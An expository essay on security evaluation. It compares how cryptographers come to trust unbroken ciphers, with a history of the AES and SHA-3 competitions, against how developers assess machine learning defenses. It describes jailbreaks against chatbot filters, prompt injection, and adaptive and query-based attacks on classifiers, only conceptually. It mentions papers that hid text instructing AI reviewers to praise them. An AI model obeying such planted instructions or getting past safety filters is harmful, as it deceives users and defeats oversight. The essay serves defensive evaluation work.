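# Trust in Unbroken Ciphers as a Model for Assuring Machine Learning Defenses

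## What it means to trust a cipher that nobody has broken

Bank payments, web pages and private messages depend on a small number of published cryptographic algorithms, and nobody has proved that the most heavily used ones are secure. Cryptographers trust them because skilled people have tried publicly for many years to break them and failed. Developers of machine learning systems now face a similar question about whether to trust their own protections, such as the filters that stop a chatbot from giving dangerous instructions. They usually have no proof either, and often offer a record of failed attacks instead.

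### Ciphers, keys and hash functions

A cipher is an algorithm that uses a key, a secret value shared by the sender and the receiver, to turn a readable message (the plaintext) into an unreadable one (the ciphertext) and back again. Julius Caesar shifted the alphabet by three letters, writing D for A, E for B and so on. His method was the shift, and his key was the number three. Anyone who knows the method can try the other shifts in a few minutes, which is why modern keys are long. A key of 128 bits (128 zeros and ones) has 2^128 possible values. Trying them all, called exhaustive search, works in principle against any cipher with a key of that length. A cipher has n bits of security when the best known attack needs about 2^n basic operations.

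In the *Cryptography* chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering*, Anderson (2020) treats the world's bitcoin miners as the most powerful adversary in existence. Together they needed about ten minutes to solve a 68-bit puzzle. An 80-bit key would take them about a month to find, and a 128-bit key 2^48 times as long, or some 280 trillion months.

Most systems today use block ciphers, which encrypt data in fixed-size blocks. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which the United States government adopted in 2001 after an open competition, works on blocks of 128 bits. It scrambles each block by repeating one step, called a round, ten times when the key has 128 bits. One round does little, but over several rounds a small change in the input spreads until, on average, half of the output bits differ. Older ciphers lacked this property. In the Playfair cipher of 1854, changing one letter of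 the plaintext often changed only one letter of the ciphertext, and with enough material an analyst could reconstruct the secret table.

A hash function turns an input of any length into a short output of fixed length, say 256 bits, which serves as a fingerprint. Police forensic tools, for example, use these fingerprints to show a court that nobody has altered the files on a seized laptop. *On the Origin of Trust* (Canteaut, 2016) describes two tasks that a good hash function should make infeasible. The first is to find a second message with the same output as a given message, which takes about 2^n tries when the output has n bits. The second is to find a collision, meaning any two messages that share an output. This takes only about 2^(n/2) tries, because any two of the messages the attacker has tried could match.

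Ciphers and hash functions are primitives, the basic building blocks of cryptography. Bellare and Rogaway (2003) explain in the *Introduction* to their course notes that a primitive doesn't solve a user's problem by itself. Engineers have to combine primitives into protocols that encrypt a conversation or authenticate a payment. Some primitives, such as RSA, come from mathematics. RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Other primitives, including block ciphers, are engineered, and failed attacks matter most for these.

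### Why practical ciphers have no unconditional proof

One cipher, the one-time pad, does have a complete proof of security. It combines each bit of the message with a fresh random key bit, and the ciphertext bit is 0 if the two agree and 1 if they differ. An eavesdropper who sees a 1 knows that the message bit was 1 and the key bit 0, or the reverse. Because the key bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1, she learns nothing about the message. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, defined a cipher as having perfect secrecy if the probability of any message, given the ciphertext, equals its probability before the ciphertext arrived. No amount of computing helps against such a cipher. Shannon also proved that its key must be at least as long as everything it protects. A company that wanted to send a terabyte in this way would first have to deliver a terabyte of key by some other secure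 route.

Practical ciphers encrypt a lot of data with one short key, so they give up perfect secrecy. An eavesdropper with unlimited time could try every key and recognize the right one by the sensible text it produces. Bellare and Rogaway describe attacks on such ciphers as "infeasible, not impossible".

A cipher designer would like to prove that any adversary who spends at most t operations succeeds with probability at most ε, for some very large t and very small ε. This claim covers every algorithm an adversary could use, including those that nobody has thought of, and computer scientists have no technique for proving such a claim about a practical cipher.

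The obstacle is related to the best-known open problem in computer science, whether P equals NP. Roughly, the question is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. A guessed key is easy to check against a few known pairs of plaintext and ciphertext, so if P equaled NP, finding the key would be easy too. A contributor to a mailing-list thread, *List of Proven Secure Ciphers / Hashes* (2014), notes that no encryption scheme would then be secure against an attacker who can obtain encryptions of messages of her choice. An unconditional proof of such security would therefore also prove that P does not equal NP. Strictly, this applies to schemes whose keys can grow without limit. AES has fixed key lengths, but nobody knows how to prove the corresponding claim for it either. A proof that P and NP differ would still not be enough to prove a cipher secure,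 because a problem can be hard in its worst cases and easy on average. Bellare and Rogaway give this as one reason why early cryptosystems based on such problems mostly failed.

Cryptographers can prove narrower claims. For AES, they can show that certain known kinds of attack are no faster than exhaustive search. One is differential cryptanalysis, which tracks how a difference between two inputs passes through the cipher's rounds. For RSA and related schemes, they can often give a reduction, a proof that anyone who breaks the scheme could also solve a problem that mathematicians believe to be hard. But Naya-Plasencia (2018) writes in *Symmetric Cryptanalysis* that general proofs for block ciphers and hash functions need unrealistic assumptions, which leaves "an empirical measure of the security: cryptanalysis", the search for ways to break a design.

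### The inference from failed attacks

Bellare and Rogaway describe the traditional way of designing a cipher as a loop in which someone proposes a solution, others search for an attack, and the designer comes back with something better when they find a damaging one. The obvious problem, they write, is that "one never knows if things are right, nor when one is finished". They also think it is hard to base a science on the knowledge that one brilliant analyst thought about a mechanism for some time and found nothing. Naya-Plasencia is more positive, saying that the more people analyze a primitive without finding weaknesses, the more reliable it is.

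The case for trusting an unbroken cipher is that able people had reason and time to break a fixed design, and would have published the result if they had succeeded. No such result has appeared, so the design probably holds, at least against attackers with comparable skill and knowledge.

How strongly a cipher's survival suggests that it is secure depends on how likely analysts were to find a flaw if it had one. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all new designs have a serious flaw, and that analysts find and publish 90 percent of these flaws. Of 100 designs, 50 are sound and 5 have a flaw that is still hidden, so the probability that a surviving design is flawed is 5 in 55, or about 9 percent. If analysts find only 10 percent of the flaws, 45 flawed designs survive alongside the 50 sound ones. The probability is then about 47 percent, and survival is almost no evidence of security.

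Five conditions decide which of these situations a design is in.

1. The target stays fixed. An analyst who studies AES today works on the same algorithm as an analyst in 2001, so their failures add up. If the designers changed it every few months, much of the earlier evidence would concern something no longer in use. Cryptographers also publish everything except the key, a practice that goes by the name of Kerckhoffs's principle.

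2. People agree on what a break is. In cryptography a break is any attack that does better than the designers claimed possible, whether or not it is practical. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Google DeepMind, gave an example in an interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*. Recovering a 128-bit AES key in 2^127 operations would still take longer than the universe will last, yet cryptographers would call AES broken and start looking for something else. Without such a line, designers could dismiss each new attack as irrelevant.

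3. The attackers are able and motivated. Good cryptanalysis takes great cleverness, and Bellare and Rogaway doubt that anyone can teach it. A design that only its authors have examined, or that is too obscure to earn anybody a reputation, has not survived very much.

4. Those who find a break publish it. An intelligence agency that could read AES traffic would have every reason to keep quiet. A company may also try to hide an attack on its own product, although such secrets are hard to keep. Public research reduces this problem without removing it, since an agency's discovery stays hidden only until some independent group makes it too. Canteaut's rule is "No public analysis, no trust".

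5. The effort is large and goes on for long enough. On AES, Carlini's summary is that "The best people have tried to break this thing and have failed", over some 25 years. A few months of attention would support a much weaker conclusion. Anderson points out that MD5 and SHA-1, historically the two most common hash functions, both turned out to be weaker against collisions than the length of their outputs suggested.

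A design can meet all five conditions and still be broken. Carlini says that somebody may find a cleverer variant of a known attack tomorrow, one that the existing proofs do not cover.

### Two learned defenses

A machine learning model consists largely of numbers, called weights, which training gradually adjusts until the model's outputs come close to the desired ones. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, contrasts this with ordinary software, where programmers write the rules directly. Even the designers of a trained model cannot reliably predict what it will do with a new input. A learned defense is a protection whose behavior comes from this kind of training.

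An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine learning system produce a wrong output. To attack an image classifier, a model that assigns labels to images, the attacker typically starts from a picture x and looks for an altered picture x′ that the model mislabels, while keeping the difference between the two within a limit ε. A common rule is that no pixel may change by more than ε. Similar attacks also work on physical objects. Rescorla cites a 3-D printed turtle that a classifier took for a rifle. One widely used defense is adversarial training, in which developers produce adversarial examples during training and teach the model to label them correctly.

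Measuring how well this works is harder than measuring ordinary accuracy. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines one common measure as the largest error, on a numerical scale, that any permitted change to a picture can cause, averaged over pictures. A few hundred samples give a fair estimate of ordinary accuracy, but finding the largest error over all permitted changes usually takes too much computation. Evaluators therefore run an attack and record the largest error it finds, which may be smaller than the true maximum. Random testing does not solve this problem, because if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1 percent chance of revealing a failure.

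The other example is a filter around a chatbot. The company that runs the chatbot trains its language model to refuse certain requests. It may then add filters, often trained models themselves, that check users' messages for dangerous requests and the model's replies for dangerous content. A jailbreak is an input designed to get past these controls.

In prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the system will process, such as an email or a web page. Language models receive the user's instructions and the outside material as a single stream of text, and may follow the planted instructions as if they were the user's. Rescorla mentions 18 research papers that contained hidden text telling AI reviewers to give a favorable review. The user is normally a victim, unaware that anything is wrong.

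Researchers usually summarize their results as an attack success rate. This may mean the share of attempts that work, or the share of target behaviors, such as answers to a list of forbidden requests, that the attack produces. Readers need to know which, because even an attack that works on only 1 percent of attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

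The evaluators' choice of attacks matters just as much. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defense. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without adaptive attacks to be of very limited use, and gradient masking shows why. Many attacks on classifiers follow the model's gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would alter the output. Some defenses distort the gradients, so these attacks fail even though the inputs that fool the model still exist. An attacker who knows about the defense can find them another way.

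### Why the comparison arises

Developers of machine learning defenses tend to support their claims much as cipher designers do. A paper that proposes a hardened classifier normally lists the attacks its authors ran and the accuracy that remained. Companies that run chatbots invite outsiders to attack their filters, then publish the results. Some classifiers have mathematical guarantees, called certified robustness, but these cover only input changes within a stated size.

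Carlini and colleagues explain that the evidence takes this form because robustness is "a negative goal", meaning that a defense is effective only if no attack can get past it. Researchers can come to believe in a defense only by trying to defeat it with adaptive attacks and failing. Cryptographers reason the same way about ciphers, but Carlini and colleagues also report that other researchers had quickly shown most proposed machine learning defenses to be ineffective. In *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, Papernot (2018) used a set of classic principles for secure computer systems, written largely with cryptography in mind, to examine what machine learning would need in order to reach comparable guarantees. He observed that an attacker's work is much easier when the defender has to commit to a design first, which applies equally to ciphers and learned defenses.

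In the interview, the host asked Carlini whether developers might arrive at a robust defense by trial and error, without understanding why it worked. Carlini replied that block cipher designers had done something close to this. They tried a design, ran all the known attacks, changed whatever had gone wrong, and after about twenty years had AES. He thought the same approach could perhaps work in machine learning, but that it would be harder, because a cipher only has to resist attack while a model must first be useful, and because the parts of a cipher are much simpler to analyze. He would prefer a working defense that nobody could explain to no defense, but he would worry that someone might later break it.

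## A fixed specification and an agreed meaning of a break

AES meets the first two of the five conditions, a fixed target and an agreed meaning of a break. Developers of learned defenses usually keep changing the system under attack, and for chatbots they have no comparable agreement on what counts as a break.

### A public design and a secret key

In an 1883 study of military ciphers, Auguste Kerckhoffs advised that a cipher system "should not require secrecy", so that an army could lose it to the enemy without trouble (quoted in Park and Park, 2026, *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*). Shannon later expressed the same assumption as "the enemy knows the system". Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, compares the design to a lock, which a thief may be unable to open without the key even if he knows exactly how it works.

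Cryptographers insist on hiding only the key, although a hidden design would presumably be harder to attack. Carlini and colleagues require that a defender can easily replace any secret the defense relies on if it leaks, and that an attacker who can query the system cannot work it out. A cipher key meets both requirements, and replacing it only means choosing 128 new random bits. A design meets neither, because it is in every device that uses it, and engineers who take such devices apart usually find it. Pavlovic gives the example of DVD copy protection. Every disc had to carry its own key to be playable, so the protection depended on people not knowing where to look.

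Publishing a design also gives analysts a fixed target. For more than a decade after AES was selected, the best attacks on its 128-bit-key version reached only seven of the ten rounds. In 2011 Khovratovich and Rechberger reached eight rounds in *A Splice-and-Cut Cryptanalysis of the AES*, with an attack that needed 2^124.8 operations and found the key 63 percent of the time. Later that year, they and a third author reached all ten. They could build on their own result and on ten years of other people's work because AES had not changed.

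The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which selects the government's cryptographic standards, takes this into account when it judges new designs. In *Security (Evaluation Criteria)*, part of a call for algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers, NIST expects analysts to understand simple schemes better than complex ones. It is also wary of schemes produced by repeatedly patching older, broken ones. Many learned defenses have a similar history, because developers collect the attacks that worked and train the next version to resist them.

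### Putting a number on the claim

The same call shows how cryptographers make "secure" a refutable claim. NIST first specifies the relevant attacks. For general-purpose encryption, an attacker who obtains the decryptions of up to 2^64 ciphertexts of her choice must still learn nothing about any other message.

It then sets a minimum amount of computation for such an attack. NIST defines five categories, each by comparison with an algorithm that people already understand, instead of requiring designers to state an exact number of bits of security. In the lowest category, breaking the new algorithm must take at least about as much computation as finding an AES-128 key by exhaustive search. NIST estimates this search at 2^143 classical gates, where a gate is an elementary logical operation in a computer. There are 2^128 keys, so the estimate allows about 2^15 (roughly 33,000) gates to test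 each one.

NIST chose this comparison because it could not predict which quantum algorithms researchers would discover or how fast quantum computers would become. A quantum computer could search for a key in fewer steps than a classical one, but only by running a very long computation without interruption. NIST therefore estimates that a quantum attack takes 2^170 gates divided by the length of the longest uninterrupted computation the attacker can run. If that length is 2^40 gates, roughly what NIST expected a quantum computer to manage in a year, the attack takes 2^130 gates. In *Update on category 1 security*, a contributor to NIST's discussion forum judged the classical attack to be 6 to 10 orders of magnitude beyond anything a nation state might manage.

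Because the line is this far beyond anyone's reach, an attack can break a cipher without endangering any messages. The best-known case is the attack on all ten rounds of AES in *Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES* (Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger, 2011). The attacker works forward from the plaintext and backward from the ciphertext, and compares the results in the middle. AES derives its round keys from the main key, and these round keys differ only slightly from one another, so the attacker can sort the possible keys into groups and reuse partial results within each group.

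The attack saves very little work. For a 128-bit key it takes 2^126.1 operations, which makes it about 3.7 times as fast as trying all 2^128 keys. It is about 4.9 times as fast for 192-bit keys and about 3 times as fast for 256-bit keys. Bogdanov and colleagues wrote that it did not threaten the practical use of AES in any way.

The Register reported the attack in *AES crypto broken by 'groundbreaking' attack* (2011). Nate Lawson, a cryptographer the reporter consulted, said that recovering a key would still take trillions of years. After readers objected to the word "broken", the editors added a note explaining that cryptographers use it in this strict sense because attacks on widely used algorithms tend to improve. Researchers had been finding better attacks on the hash function MD5, for example, since the mid-1990s, well before the 2004 paper that many people remember as breaking it.

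Even so, nobody replaced AES. In the interview described earlier, Carlini predicted that cryptographers would start looking for another cipher if an attack took 2^127 operations. The biclique attack takes slightly fewer, but Lawson commented in 2011 that there was no better cipher to use. Cryptographers agree on whether a break has happened, and then decide separately what to do about it.

Nobody will ever run the biclique attack, but other cryptographers can check it by counting the operations in AES and testing parts of the attack on a computer. Nobody can yet calculate the work needed to defeat a large trained model, so its owner normally learns of a weakness when somebody demonstrates a working attack, and gets much less warning than users of MD5 did.

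### What counts as breaking a learned defense

Researchers who defend image classifiers have come closest to a rule like cryptography's. Carlini and colleagues ask that every defense come with a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. For example, a designer might claim that a classifier withstands every change with an L2 norm of at most 1.5. (The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels.) Anyone who makes the classifier fail within this limit has broken the defense. A critic who makes it fail with another kind of change, such as altering every pixel by a little less than 0.1, has learned something useful but has not refuted the claim. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, the claim is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

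A size limit describes only a small part of what people want from a classifier. Carlini and colleagues concede that it does not match real threats very well, although a classifier that fails even this test will almost certainly fail more realistic ones. Carlini's slides for his talk *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning* show altered pictures with the same L2 distortion of 75, presumably because they look very different to a person.

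David Evans's lectures, *FOSAD Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2019), examine other definitions. One counts any nearby input that changes the classifier's output. Every useful classifier has such inputs, because it must switch from one answer to another somewhere. Another counts only the nearby inputs that the classifier labels wrongly. A perfect classifier has none, but applying this definition requires knowing the right label for every altered picture, and a method that could supply those labels could replace the classifier.

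Harmful text raises the same difficulty, and limiting the size of the attacker's change does not help, because the number of words changed in a request has little to do with whether the answer is dangerous. Malware is easier to judge. The altered program must evade the detector and still do its damage, and an analyst can run it to check. For a chatbot, a person or another model has to read the reply and judge whether it would help someone cause harm. Graders can reasonably disagree about a reply that is correct but incomplete, or detailed but wrong.

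Graders' errors also limit what a developer can claim. Suppose a company says that attacks on its filter succeed less than 1 percent of the time, but the grader wrongly marks 2 percent of harmless replies as harmful. Even a perfect filter would appear to break the claim. If the grader instead overlooked half of the harmful replies, it would approve a filter that fails 1.5 percent of the time. Cryptographers don't have this problem with a recovered AES key, which is easy to check.

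### From one in 2^128 to one in two

Carlini's slides include a comparison of attack success rates in different branches of security, which he credits to Evans.

| Field | Attack success aimed at | Counted as broken | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 2^-128 | 2^-127 | 2 times |
| Systems security | 2^-32 (1 in 4.3 billion) | 2^-20 (1 in a million) | 4,096 times |
| Machine learning | 2^-1 (1 in 2) | 2^0 (every time) | 2 times |

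The comparison grew out of a table in Evans (2017), *Shrinking and Exploring Adversarial Search Spaces*, which compared the three fields by the chance that a random guess succeeds. It also lists proofs as required in cryptography, common in systems security and rare in adversarial machine learning. The last row of Carlini's version is probably partly a joke, since it implies that a defense is unbroken until the attack works every time. The gap between the fields is real, though. A filter that stopped 99.9 percent of attacks would be a great success for a machine learning team, but its failure rate would still be about a thousand times the level at which a systems engineer would call it broken.

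The figures are also derived differently. The 2^-128 figure is calculated, not measured, as the chance of guessing a random 128-bit key, and it holds as long as nobody finds a method better than guessing. A classifier ordinarily has no random key, so its developers have to estimate an attack's success rate from experiments. To show with 95 percent confidence that an attack succeeds less often than 2^-20, they would need about 3 million independent attempts that all fail. Even then, the result would apply only to that attack.

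Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, tried to defend a classifier with a secret key, a permutation that scrambled the order of the pixels before the image reached the model. They made everything else public. They reported that the defense worked, but they tested it against only two existing attacks on two sets of small grayscale images. They also had to assume that the attacker never sees the scrambled image, because she could then easily discover the key. Changing the key requires training a new model, which takes much more work than changing a cipher's key.

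Carlini asks in the slides whether machine learning security now resembles cryptography in the 1990s, when a mature field was about to choose AES. He thinks it may be further behind, and claims that "We are crypto pre-Shannon". Before the 1940s, people designed and attacked ciphers ingeniously, but nobody had defined what a secure cipher would have to achieve. Shannon's perfect secrecy was the first such definition. In the 1980s Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined semantic security, which suits practical ciphers and requires that an eavesdropper gain no advantage from having the ciphertext. Evans repeats Carlini's phrase beside a list of cryptography's definitions, and asks whether machine learning can develop threat models as precise as these.

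The claim is slightly unfair to research on image classifiers, which has an exact definition, though one that is too narrow. It fits chatbot filters better, although Carlini (2019) made it before these filters became a major concern. Without a shared definition, failed attacks are hard to combine as evidence. One tester may have been looking for any forbidden reply and another for complete and correct instructions, so their failures support different claims.

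### A filter that changes every month

Updates make the record even harder to interpret. Suppose a company retrains its filter on the first day of every month, and outside testers try and fail 1,000 times to get past each version. At the end of December, the company can truthfully say that 12,000 attacks failed that year, but only the 1,000 in December targeted the current filter.

The company can recover part of the rest by sending the other 11,000 saved messages to the December version. This takes little effort and may show that retraining has reintroduced an old weakness. It is still a weaker test than the original, because a skilled tester studies each refusal and adjusts the next message. The messages saved in March were adapted to the weak points of the March filter, so they are no longer an adaptive attack against the December one. A failed attack from March still counts fully as evidence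 only if it failed because of something that has not changed, such as a fixed rule that rejects very long messages.

A rough calculation shows how much evidence the company may lose. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that half of all new designs have a serious flaw, and that one month of testing finds such a flaw 30 percent of the time.

- If the filter never changed, twelve months without a break would reduce the chance that it is flawed from 50 percent to about 1.4 percent.
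- If each retraining produced an entirely new filter, only December's testing would count, and the chance would be about 41 percent.
- If each retraining halved the value of all earlier testing, the year would be worth about two months, and the chance would be about 33 percent.

The third case is probably the most realistic because successive versions share much of their training data, but the halving is a guess. A company that kept its old versions could measure the real figure by testing how often attacks on one version also work on the next.

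Retraining also sets attackers back, a benefit this calculation leaves out. Someone who has spent weeks finding a way past the March filter may have to start again in April. A company can therefore have good reasons to keep changing its filter, even though each change weakens the evidence that the filter is secure.

### The dispute over secrecy

Many companies also keep the weights of their models and filters secret. Security engineers criticize such protection as "security by obscurity". In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) call the preference for openness a hard-won consensus, but add that much of its basis is folklore and institutional memory, with few written records.

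Pavlovic argues against the consensus among cryptographers, who let the attacker probe the system as much as she likes while the system learns nothing about her. He thinks this gives away an advantage. In his model, an attacker and a defender have equal forces and territories with borders of equal length, and each can see the other's next move wherever their own territory surrounds the opponent. A defender who guards a compact fortress eventually loses because the attacker can surround it and see everything, but one who gives up some ground as bait can watch the attacker come in, and wins. Pavlovic concludes that defenders improve their odds by studying their attackers and hiding their own methods.

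He calls this a toy model, and it assumes the attacker takes every bait. He also concedes that reverse engineering is easy and that obscurity fades over time, so the defender has to keep renewing it. A company that retrains its filter every month and watches for suspicious users is doing roughly what he recommends.

Park and Park argue against secrecy with a model in which hackers choose which system to examine. Good hackers report the flaws they find, and bad hackers exploit them. Bad hackers tend to gain more from a flaw because they can sell it or use it for extortion. An open system is free to examine, but a closed one is not. Suppose a flaw is worth 10 to a bad hacker and 2 to a good one, and a closed system costs 3 to examine. Then only bad hackers have a reason to look for flaws in the closed system, while both kinds have a reason to examine an open one.

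Park and Park prove that this effect holds in every equilibrium, meaning every case in which no hacker would gain by choosing differently. If somebody finds a flaw, that person is more likely to be a bad hacker when the system is closed than when it is open. With enough hackers, closed systems are also more likely to be successfully attacked overall. The number needed is not very large. If an average of five hackers examine a system, the chance that nobody examines it is below 1 percent.

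The two models differ mainly in who takes part. Pavlovic's model has one attacker and one defender, with no friendly researchers for secrecy to drive away. Park and Park include such researchers and assume that their reports lead to repairs. That assumption is reasonable for ordinary software, where a programmer can correct the faulty line, but less certain for a trained model, where retraining may stop the reported attack and leave close variants working. Park and Park's theory also covers only one argument for openness, and they have not tested it on data.

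Secret weights don't meet the requirements for a good secret either. Replacing them means retraining the model, and attackers can often do without them. Evans reports an experiment in which the attackers saw only a classifier's outputs. They started with pictures that fooled their own models, then improved them by querying the target. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they made the target give a wrong label of their choice for 98 percent of the pictures, using about 30,000 queries per success. Adversarial training helped more than secrecy did. A similar attack on an adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits succeeded only 7 percent of the time, even though any wrong label counted as a success.

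Publishing everything, as cryptographers do, creates a risk for chatbots that neither model includes. A cipher's design is useless for reading messages without the key, but anyone who has a chatbot's weights can run it without the filter. A company can avoid this by publishing how the filter works and showing the weights only to selected testers. Their tests are still better evidence than attacks by outsiders who know nothing about the filter because, as Carlini and colleagues note, a defense that withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands a less informed one, but the reverse isn't true. However, a company that selects its testers will have fewer of them, and perhaps not the most hostile ones.

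### What developers could copy

Developers could adopt two habits from cryptography without proving anything. One is to freeze and archive the versions that they test. A hash of the weights file would identify each version exactly, and testers could cite it in their reports. Researchers with a new attack could then try it on last year's filter as well as this year's, and find out whether the retraining in between made any difference.

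The other habit is to state the claim before testing starts. Following NIST's example, a company would describe the attacker, the effort the filter should withstand, and the result that would count as a break. It might claim that nobody who knows the filter's design and sends at most 10,000 messages can obtain usable answers to more than 2 of 100 listed questions, as judged by a named panel using published rules. If the company settled these points after testing, it could dismiss a successful attack as out of scope or call the answers unusable.

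A company that freezes its filter leaves known holes open. It could instead keep updating the public filter and freeze a reference copy for testers every few months. The copy would have to stay close to the public version for the results to mean much, but the closer it was, the more useful it would be to real attackers for practice.

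## How the AES and SHA-3 competitions tested their candidates

When NIST chose AES, it published its requirements before any designs arrived and did not let the designers change their ciphers while others were attacking them. It also invited many teams to enter, which gave each team a reason to look for flaws in the others' work.

### DES, a contest with one entry

AES replaced the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which came out of a much less open process. The National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, asked for proposals in 1973 and got a disappointing response. Bernstein (2024), in *Cryptographic competitions*, counts DES as the first such competition, although only one design, from IBM, reached the evaluation. Bernstein, a cryptographer, has entered these contests and organized one, and his survey is largely critical of them.

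The head of IBM's project said in 1978 that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, "did not dictate a single wire". According to an internal NSA history, which the government had to release in part in 2008 and 2013, the agency had given him a security clearance and worked with him on the cipher. NSA officials wanted a standard that would resist every attack except trying all the keys, and they tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48. They compromised on 56 bits.

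NSA also helped to strengthen the substitution tables, which replace small groups of bits with others. After academic researchers published differential cryptanalysis, a member of the IBM team disclosed that the designers had already known about the technique and built DES to resist it. Until then, outsiders could not tell whether NSA had improved the tables or hidden a weakness in them. They could see that the key was short, and the academic cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman objected to its length for years. In 1998 a purpose-built machine found a DES key in 56 hours.

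In *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, Smid (2021), who led the work on AES at NIST, recalls that by the late 1990s the agency expected trouble winning acceptance for any cipher that the government had designed and evaluated by itself. So it decided to have outsiders do most of the design and evaluation.

### How NIST chose AES

In January 1997 NIST published draft requirements for AES and asked for comments. Seventy-three people came to a workshop that April and agreed that the new cipher should support keys of 128 and 256 bits. Smid considers this very significant, because the government had always chosen the key length itself. The final call, in September, asked for a block cipher with 128-bit blocks and keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits, free for anyone to use worldwide. Each team had to submit a complete specification, source code, and its own analysis of how well the design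 resisted known attacks.

The finalists' designers also tried to show that they had not hidden a weakness in their ciphers. *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001) compares their explanations. Serpent's designers generated its substitution tables from those of DES by a fixed procedure. The designers of Rijndael, the eventual winner, generated its table with a mathematical formula and said that anyone who distrusted the table could substitute another.

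NIST received 21 AES submissions by the June 1998 deadline. Six were incomplete, which left 15 candidates from twelve countries. In August about 200 people met in California, where the teams presented their designs and audience members proposed attacks on the spot. NIST allowed no changes to the designs during this first round.

By the second conference, in Rome in March 1999, cryptanalysts had claimed attacks on five of the 15 candidates: LOKI97, FROG, MAGENTA, DEAL and SAFER+. The organizers asked participants which designs should go forward, and 104 responded. Rijndael got 77 votes in favor and one against, while LOKI97 and FROG each got one in favor and 86 against. NIST treated the poll as unofficial, but the five finalists it named that August were the poll's top five: Rijndael, RC6, Twofish, MARS and Serpent.

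Teams could make small changes between the competition's rounds, and the MARS team revised how its cipher derived round keys. The designs then stayed unchanged while teams analyzed their rivals' ciphers. Members of the Twofish team helped find the strongest attacks on shortened versions of Rijndael. One broke nine of the fourteen rounds that Rijndael uses with a 256-bit key, but the attacker also needed encryptions under 255 other keys related to the secret one. The MARS team argued that RC6 depended too heavily on a single kind of operation. Designers also analyzed their own ciphers. Rijndael's specification described an attack on six rounds that others then extended, and the Twofish team explained why an attack it had claimed on Twofish did not work.

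NIST had few cryptographers and had generally relied on NSA to judge the strength of ciphers, but for AES it relied on public analysis. It received 37 papers for the third conference, in New York in April 2000, and 136 sets of comments during the second round, and posted all of them on its website. On a panel at the conference, someone asked a member of each finalist team which cipher they would choose other than their own. Four chose Rijndael, if it had at least 18 rounds, and the Rijndael designer on the panel chose RC6.

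The selection team decided against giving each finalist a numerical score because people would dispute the weights. It also decided against naming a backup cipher. Manufacturers said that their customers would demand the backup as well, and nobody could know whether a future attack on the winner would also affect the runner-up. NIST announced Rijndael on October 2, 2000, and published its reasons. Nechvatal and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had found an attack on any of the five complete ciphers, so judging how secure they were was "largely guesswork", as with any unbroken cipher. After another round of public comment, NIST issued the standard in November 2001.

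NIST and NSA discussed what to do if NSA reported a classified weakness in a candidate, since NIST would then have had to drop the design without saying why. They found no good answer, but the situation did not arise. NSA chose not to enter a cipher. Smid thinks a win would have made some people suspect a sham, and a loss would have embarrassed the agency.

### SHA-3 and the post-quantum competition

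NIST used much the same procedure to choose a new hash function, SHA-3. It opened the competition in November 2007, after cryptanalysts had made rapid progress against the existing hash functions. It accepted 51 of the 64 submissions, then cut these to 14 in July 2009 and to five in December 2010. NIST gave the public 18 months to review the finalists, twice as long as for AES.

Speeds were also easier to compare this time. During the AES competition, researchers who tested the candidates mostly used their own programs and got conflicting results. For SHA-3, Bernstein and Tanja Lange ran a public benchmarking project that anyone could add programs to. By late 2009 it covered 180 implementations of 66 hash functions, and it became NIST's main source of data on software speed.

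The competitions differed more in what NIST wanted from the winner. AES had to replace DES, which was failing. SHA-2, the family of hash functions that NIST already recommended, had no known break, so SHA-3 would supplement it. NIST therefore had a reason to prefer a design unlike SHA-2.

In October 2012 NIST chose Keccak, which keeps an internal state of 1,600 bits. Keccak mixes a piece of the message into part of the state, scrambles the whole state, and repeats this until the message runs out, then reads the output from the state. SHA-2 instead compresses the message with a step built like a block cipher, as MD5 and SHA-1 do. An attack that exploited SHA-2's structure would probably not carry over to Keccak, and NIST gave this as one reason for its choice. Another was that Keccak performed very well in areas where SHA-2 did not.

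Keccak had received slightly less analysis than three of the other finalists, BLAKE, Grøstl and Skein. NIST accepted this, which was reasonable because a function designed differently from SHA-2 is less likely to share its flaws. Suppose that SHA-2 and its companion each have a 5 percent chance of a serious hidden flaw. The probability that both fail is 0.25 percent if the flaws are independent, but 5 percent if the designs are so similar that they share any flaw. Achieving most of that reduction in risk justifies a little less testing.

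Fixing the requirements in advance also had a drawback. The version of SHA-3 with the longest output had to withstand 2^512 operations by an attacker looking for an input that matches a given output. Bernstein calls this level of security useless, because no attacker could come near it, and says it made SHA-3 considerably slower than necessary. To reach it, Keccak has to keep 1,024 bits of its state out of direct contact with the message, which leaves room for only 576 bits of message between scrambles, compared with 1,088 in the version with 256-bit outputs.

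NIST's next large competition, which began in 2017, was for public-key algorithms that can withstand quantum computers. It was the largest of the contests Bernstein counts. The months in the table run from the submission deadline to the selection.

| Competition | What it selected | Candidates at each stage | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES | Block cipher | 1, 1 | 26 |
| AES | Block cipher | 15, 5, 1 | 28 |
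| eSTREAM | Stream ciphers | 34, 27, 16, 8 | 36 |
| SHA-3 | Hash function | 51, 14, 5, 1 | 48 |
| CAESAR | Ciphers that also detect tampering | 56, 29, 15, 7, 6 | 59 |
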